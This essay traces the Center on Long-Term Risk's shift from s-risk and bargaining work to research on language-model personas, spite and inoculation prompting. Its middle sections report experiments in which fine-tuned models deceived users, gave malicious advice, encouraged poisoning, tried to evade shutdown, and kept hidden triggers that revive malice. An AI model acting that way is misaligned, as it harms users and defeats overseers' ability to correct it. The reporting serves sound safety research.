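CLR's choice of conflict work assumed that suffering-focused researchers were relatively good at it. In 2023 Gloor, who had left CLR by then, questioned this, arguing that alignment researchers might have the comparative advantage in reducing s-risks from AI. He asked some of them to give s-risks part of their attention. CLR itself was moving closer to alignment, and by 2026 one of its two research agendas was about the character of single language models.

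### Drawn by the stakes

Researchers usually notice a problem and then ask how to fix it, but Gloor recalled that he and his colleagues had worked in the opposite direction. They started from a class of outcomes that would be overwhelmingly bad by their values, asked whether anything like it could happen, and then concentrated on the most likely and severe scenarios. The possible scale of the suffering drew them in, rather than evidence that it was likely or that they could prevent it. Gloor acknowledged that people who search for disasters this way tend to overrate the ones they find, and that they have picked their field for its importance, whether or not their skills fit it. Apart from strong motivation, he saw no reason to expect them to be especially good at finding solutions.

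The usual approach to s-risks also required forecasting a world that AI had already transformed, in far more detail than forecasters have a record of getting right. Gloor thought people could influence the distant future without predicting its details by shaping the goals of the first powerful AI systems, because an agent keeps pursuing its goals in circumstances nobody foresaw. He wanted designers to follow Yudkowsky's principle of hyperexistential separation, to keep malevolent instincts out of AI systems, and to stop early systems from modelling distant superintelligences. He also worried about powerful systems with little to lose. An AI that only wants to make paperclips, for example, finds an empty universe and a human utopia about equally bad, since neither contains many paperclips, so it may bargain recklessly.

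All of this requires knowing how developers train AI systems and how those systems work internally. Alignment researchers had that knowledge, and the s-risk researchers mostly did not. Gloor noted that CLR had recently begun to work with language models, but he still saw a large gap between the two groups.

His point changes the example of Ines and Omar. In a year, Ines could produce 4 units of alignment work or 3 of conflict work, and Omar could produce 8 or 2. Suppose conflict work turns out to require experience of training large models, and Ines can produce only 1 unit of it. Each of them now gives up 4 units of alignment work per unit of conflict work, so she no longer has an advantage in conflict work. With Ines on conflict and Omar on alignment, they produce 8 units of alignment work and 1 of conflict work. They would produce the same if Ines worked on alignment and Omar spent half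 his year on conflict. If Ines could produce only half a unit of conflict work, Omar should do it instead, because it would take him a quarter of his year and the pair would produce 10 units of alignment work instead of 8.

The 1, like the 3, is a guess, and it depends on the kind of conflict work. Proving theorems about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) requires game theory, where Ines may still have an advantage. Gloor's doubt applies to work on the goals that trained systems develop.

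He also limited his appeal to alignment researchers who habitually think about how the whole future might unfold, rather than specialists in one technical problem. He mainly asked them to watch for promising interventions, because it might be too early to do more. Alignment work had also been hard to do well before it became clear that existing machine learning methods could lead fairly directly to human-level AI.

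### Why Gloor still wanted separate s-risk work

Gloor did not think ordinary alignment research would take care of s-risks, even if alignment researchers have the right skills. Someone who expects alignment to fail can still influence what kind of misaligned AI results, favouring features that make vast suffering less likely. Alignment research might also make near misses more common, as he had argued in 2018. He was unsure how much this counted against it, because AI companies would keep trying to align their systems even if every researcher from effective altruism stopped. But since nobody could say whether an additional year of alignment work raised or lowered s-risks, he expected its effect to be smaller than that of the best targeted measures. People with different values could therefore support both, and together they could make alignment more likely and still reduce s-risks overall.

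This leaves the work to people who have the skills but mostly lack the motive. Gloor offered them reasons that do not require suffering-focused values. They might be unsure of their own values, or accept a duty to prevent great harm to other people's values when doing so requires little sacrifice. He compared them with parents who want many children but still owe each child reasonable precautions against a miserable life.

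These are good reasons to give s-risks some attention when doing so takes little effort, but much weaker reasons for someone like Omar to give up half a year of alignment work. Gloor accepted that what each person did would depend on their values and on the other work they would have to set aside. In his view, the people best able to do s-risk work were unlikely to do much of it unprompted. Suffering-focused researchers could try to recruit them or acquire the missing skills themselves.

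### From conflict to spite

CLR's early work with language models was still mainly concerned with suffering that one AI system deliberately creates in a conflict with another. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) expected people to use these models in negotiations and disputes, and called for tests of how the models behave across many kinds of cooperation problem. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* set out a plan to identify the properties that would make AI systems more likely to take part in catastrophic conflict, and to measure them in current systems.

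Spite links that concern to the later work on character. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what other agents want. The definition includes vengefulness and hatred of particular groups as well as a general wish to harm.

In an invented example, two systems contest a prize worth 100. Each would lose 20 by fighting, and each believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each expects 40 from a fight, so both prefer an equal split, which gives them 50. If both are spiteful, and each subtracts half of its opponent's payoff from its own, the split is worth only 25 to each. Each expects its opponent to get 20 from a fight, so a fight is worth 40 minus 10, or 30, and both choose to fight. A spiteful system might also create suffering without any dispute, because it values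 the harm.

CLR described four ways in which training might produce spite:

- Other agents give way to an opponent that visibly accepts losses in order to hurt them, so spite can pay as a form of commitment.
- Training can reward harm directly. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, an agent that could earn 5 while its rival earns 6, or 3 while its rival earns nothing, survives only by choosing the 3.
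- A system that imitates people may copy their taste for revenge.
- Spite might appear as an accident of how a system extends its training to new situations.

Some remedies look easy. Developers could judge agents by their own scores rather than their rank, replace zero-sum games, and remove vengeful examples from the training data. Distinguishing spite from justified deterrence is harder, but it matters because an agent that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit. Rivals might also offer worse deals to an aligned AI they know to be less spiteful. CLR expected this effect to be small, partly because rivals would often not know how spiteful an AI was. It judged that reducing spite was moderately more likely to do good than harm.

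CLR expected this work to matter most if alignment failed. Agents tend to protect their preferences, so a system that developed without spite might stay that way even if its other goals went wrong. This requires motivations formed early in training to predictably affect a system's final goals, and CLR was not confident that they do. It wrote that it had no comparative advantage in settling this question and expected the answer to come from alignment researchers or others in machine learning. Its best idea for influencing a misaligned AI depended on research that, as Gloor had said, others were better placed to do.

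### New plans and new leaders

In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to build a field of its own. Its *2025 Plans* said that many promising technical measures against s-risks would be carried out through the AI safety community, the leading AI laboratories and governments' AI safety institutes. The organisation planned to spend most of its research effort on language-model experiments that outsiders could understand and value, and to be known as a leader in one relevant area by the end of the year.

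CLR considered three subjects and chose personas, the consistent characters that language models display across many situations. The other two were how models behave in long interactions with each other, which was the closest to conflict work, and AI assistants for research on strategy. CLR meant to choose according to tractability, fit with its team and opportunities for collaboration. It did not list neglectedness as a criterion, although it thought AI companies would neglect assistants for conceptual research.

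CLR's leadership changed in the same months. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director. Taylor left at the end of August for Forethought, another research organisation, and Niels Warncke took over the empirical work. The departures of 2024 and 2025 also reduced CLR's efforts to bring new people into the field, though its summer 2025 fellowship drew a record number of applications and took four fellows.

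In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) explained that she expected to do more good on other long-term priorities, largely because her ethical views differed from CLR's. She was not suffering-focused. Hers is only one case, but it fits the argument from values fairly well. She led research on s-risks competently despite having different values, then judged that her effort was worth more elsewhere. A field that depends on such people will probably lose some of them.

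### A narrow lesson and a malicious character

The research on personas grew out of an experiment on code. Warncke and outside researchers, among them Jan Betley and Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI, fine-tuned language models on programming tasks in which the assistant's answers contained undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and deceived users. According to summaries on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page, up to half of the responses were misaligned in some cases. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear in their tests when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

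Security flaws are harmful, so one might suspect that the models had simply learned to do harm. Later experiments used milder material.

| Training examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Code with undisclosed security flaws | Misaligned answers in up to half of cases |
| More than 1,000 examples of exploiting the scoring of harmless tasks, such as writing a poem | GPT-4.1 fantasised about dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown |
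| Unpopular tastes in music, architecture and the like | GPT-4.1 gave 15.9 per cent misaligned answers |

Taylor, Chua and colleagues reported the experiment on gaming a score, which developers call reward hacking, in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*. CLR itself ran the experiment on tastes, which is the most surprising of the experiments because liking out-of-tune recorder solos harms nobody.

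Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) offer an explanation in *A Case for Model Persona Research*. A model that has learned to predict human writing has also learned which traits go together, so further training that brings out one trait of a character tends to bring out the others, including traits absent from the training examples. In most of the texts a model has seen, someone who secretly plants flaws in a customer's program is likely to be a bad person in other ways too.

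Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a character inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They work at OpenAI and could study the model's internal activity, which they split into 2.1 million components, each tending to correspond to a recognisable theme. They picked out the 1,000 components whose activity had increased after training on bad advice, and tested whether strengthening or weakening each one changed the model's behaviour. They called the component with the strongest effect the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

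They also produced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. In some of the reasoning models, the chain of thought described playing a "bad boy" character. Further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar components in four models whose weights are public. Strengthening a single component produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When the Bonn group searched a million web documents for text that activated these components, they found recurring stories of villains and domination. This is a plausible lead for keeping malice out of future systems, but the match does not prove that a model trained without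 such stories would lack the malicious character.

### Inoculation prompting

CLR's main contribution to a remedy was inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, most of them at CLR, introduced it in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) with a toy problem. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and then tested the model without it, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already prompts the model to write in Spanish, so training does little to make Spanish a general habit. The instruction doesn't prompt capitals, so the model still learns those as a general habit.

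They did the same with malice, telling the model before each example of insecure code that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". After training, without that instruction, the model still wrote insecure code but was far less malicious in other conversations. The same sentence also worked for reward hacking and unpopular tastes. This makes the method useful to developers who cannot remove every bad example from their data. Some prompts still brought the malice back. An inoculated model could become broadly misaligned again when told that it wrote insecure code, and the researchers could not explain why.

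In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, including Tan, found that this was a general problem. They tested three remedies: mixing bad examples with good ones, following bad training with good training, and inoculation. Each made models look safe on the usual questions, but particular cues could still bring out some malicious behaviour.

In one test, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. When asked to answer in the format of a Python program, a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. In another test, they trained a model on recipes, including some for poisonous fish dishes. It behaved well when a user was bored on a road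 trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

With inoculation, the instruction used in training became a trigger. So did harmless instructions of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning. Anthropic has used inoculation in training its released models, and Dubiński and colleagues think both conditions probably hold there.

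Hidden triggers matter more to people who worry about worst cases than to most developers. A company can reasonably welcome a method that makes bad answers rare in ordinary use. But that offers little reassurance to someone who fears a single powerful system with cruel tendencies, because the system could still act on them in the one situation where it matters.

CLR's researchers and their collaborators have since worked on the triggers. In one method, they left the instruction off examples they were confident were safe and used varied ordinary prompts instead. When these examples were only 5 per cent of the data, repeating them until they made up a quarter of the training reduced the leakage to the level of a model trained on clean data.

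### Did the division of labour fail, or move?

In its review of 2025, CLR said it studied personas because it thought malicious ones were an alignment failure "especially concerning from an s-risk perspective". CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, which Warncke wrote, adds that alignment is not a yes-or-no matter. If an AI is going to be misaligned, CLR would much prefer it to be indifferent to people than malicious, and cooperative than uncooperative. The agenda also widened CLR's focus from suffering that arises from conflict, the subject of its earlier experiments, to include systems that want to create suffering for any reason, with emphasis on spite, sadism and a taste for punishment.

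This could be seen as the failure of the original plan. CLR had left alignment to others because conflict was neglected, and five years later most of its experiments were about how training shapes a single model. Warncke, Riché and Tan expect that preventing malicious personas would reduce the risk of extinction as well as s-risks, so people concerned with extinction have their own reasons to do this work. They took it up quickly. OpenAI's study came out in the same year as the original experiment. According to CLR's review, Anthropic found in concurrent and follow-up work that inoculation was effective against reward hacking and the misalignment it causes. By the end of 2025, Shallow Review's *Character training and persona steering* treated the subject as an area of AI safety in its own right. Gloor's point about skills also applies to access, since OpenAI's researchers could look inside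 GPT-4o while CLR's had to fine-tune OpenAI's models through the company's public service.

The other interpretation is that CLR moved to a part of alignment that others still neglect. The measures used in the follow-up studies give this some support. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Their 44 test questions covered health, dangerous activities, power, ways to make money and similar topics, and no category was about cruelty. By this measure, a model that suggests robbing a bank and one that enjoys tormenting others are both misaligned. That is sensible for a company, which wants neither, but CLR cares most about the difference between them. Other researchers have studied malicious characters without asking which kind of malice would be worst.

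CLR's own published experiments mostly did not address this either. The study of tastes used the same general questions as the original experiment, and the work on inoculation was about controlling which traits spread, such as malice or speaking Spanish. The research closest to CLR's distinctive concern was an unpublished project, funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, on whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful in general. So there was a neglected area, but CLR had published little in it by the end of 2025.

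The change also looks less like a reversal when compared with the group's older plans. Gloor's fail-safe measures of 2016 and Baumann's worst-case safety of 2018 already aimed to make misaligned systems less terrible. Conflict work needed something similar anyway, because surrogate goals fail against a threatener who enjoys carrying out threats. The biggest change was in method, as CLR now studied trained models, which Gloor had said someone should do, and worked with people who understood them. The old division between fields describes this poorly, since a researcher can use alignment methods to study a question that alignment researchers would not put first.

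How well this approach works depends on how much future systems resemble present ones. Warncke, Riché and Tan concede that harmful traits may be useful for almost any goal, in which case heavy training would produce them whatever character a model started with. They also say their claim that an assistant's character recombines characters from human writing is more likely to hold for training on instructions than for the trial-and-error training that companies increasingly use. One reader asked which of the enormous number of possible characters matter, and thought studying them all would be intractable.

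### Where the work stood in 2026

In its summer update, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it would narrow its work on personas to malevolent ones and promised an updated agenda. It gave no reason for the change. The decision fits the argument from neglectedness, since much larger groups were by then working on the broader question of how traits spread in training.

CLR kept the bargaining work going on a smaller scale. Of the eight research fellows who started in June 2026, six worked on personas, one on SPIs and one on strategy. CLR blamed a lack of capacity for its slow progress on SPIs, but its own choices contributed to that lack, which can't be explained entirely by a shortage of suitable people. When it asked donors for $400,000 at the end of 2025, it wanted to hire one to three researchers for experiments on personas, one for a separate project on when interventions against s-risks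 are safe to carry out, and a community coordinator, but nobody for SPI research. This doesn't show that CLR had lost faith in SPIs, which it still described as one of the most robust ways to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

CLR tried to find more of them with a standalone online course, the SPI Fundamentals Program, which ran from 3 to 28 August 2026 and took five to seven hours a week. It was open to people with backgrounds such as game theory, economics or philosophy, and they did not need to know CLR's research. Participants could then do a week-long paid project, and CLR planned to use the programme to judge candidates for SPI posts. This is Ines's route, and Gloor's doubt applies least to the skills it requires. One researcher joined the experimental side in June. Tan, who had led the inoculation work, had been on sabbatical since May with an alignment team at another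 organisation, and the move might become permanent.

CLR now gives its focus as "harmful propensities in AI systems and cooperation failures between such systems", and describes the priorities it published in August 2020 as outdated. Its agenda from that year still influences its work, mainly on SPIs. DiGiovanni has drafted plans for SPI research in 2027, which he expects to revise after comments from experts. CLR has not yet published a review of 2026. Cook posted the previous review on 4 December 2025, and the latest organisational update on CLR's home page is from 21 July 2026.

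The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* makes an argument that relies on neither game theory nor experience with language models. It proposes a field that would study how the institutions, policies and norms around AI can reduce suffering as effectively as possible. Researchers in this field would examine existing proposals, which people usually justify by national security, economic stability or the risk of extinction, and ask whether they also reduce suffering and how to change them if they do not. They would pay particular attention to animals, artificial minds and the distant future, and would choose topics by importance, tractability and neglectedness.

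By the post's own account, many of the resulting measures, such as better testing of AI systems and more international cooperation, would overlap with what others already propose. This makes it easier to find allies but harder to establish how much the work adds. Gloor had noted in 2023 that work on social values and political culture needs less technical background, which gives people outside machine learning a better chance of being useful. He added that such work can have a lasting effect only if humans stay in control of the future. Conflict is one of several dangers in the proposal, alongside misuse, the concentration of power and the spread of harmful institutions.
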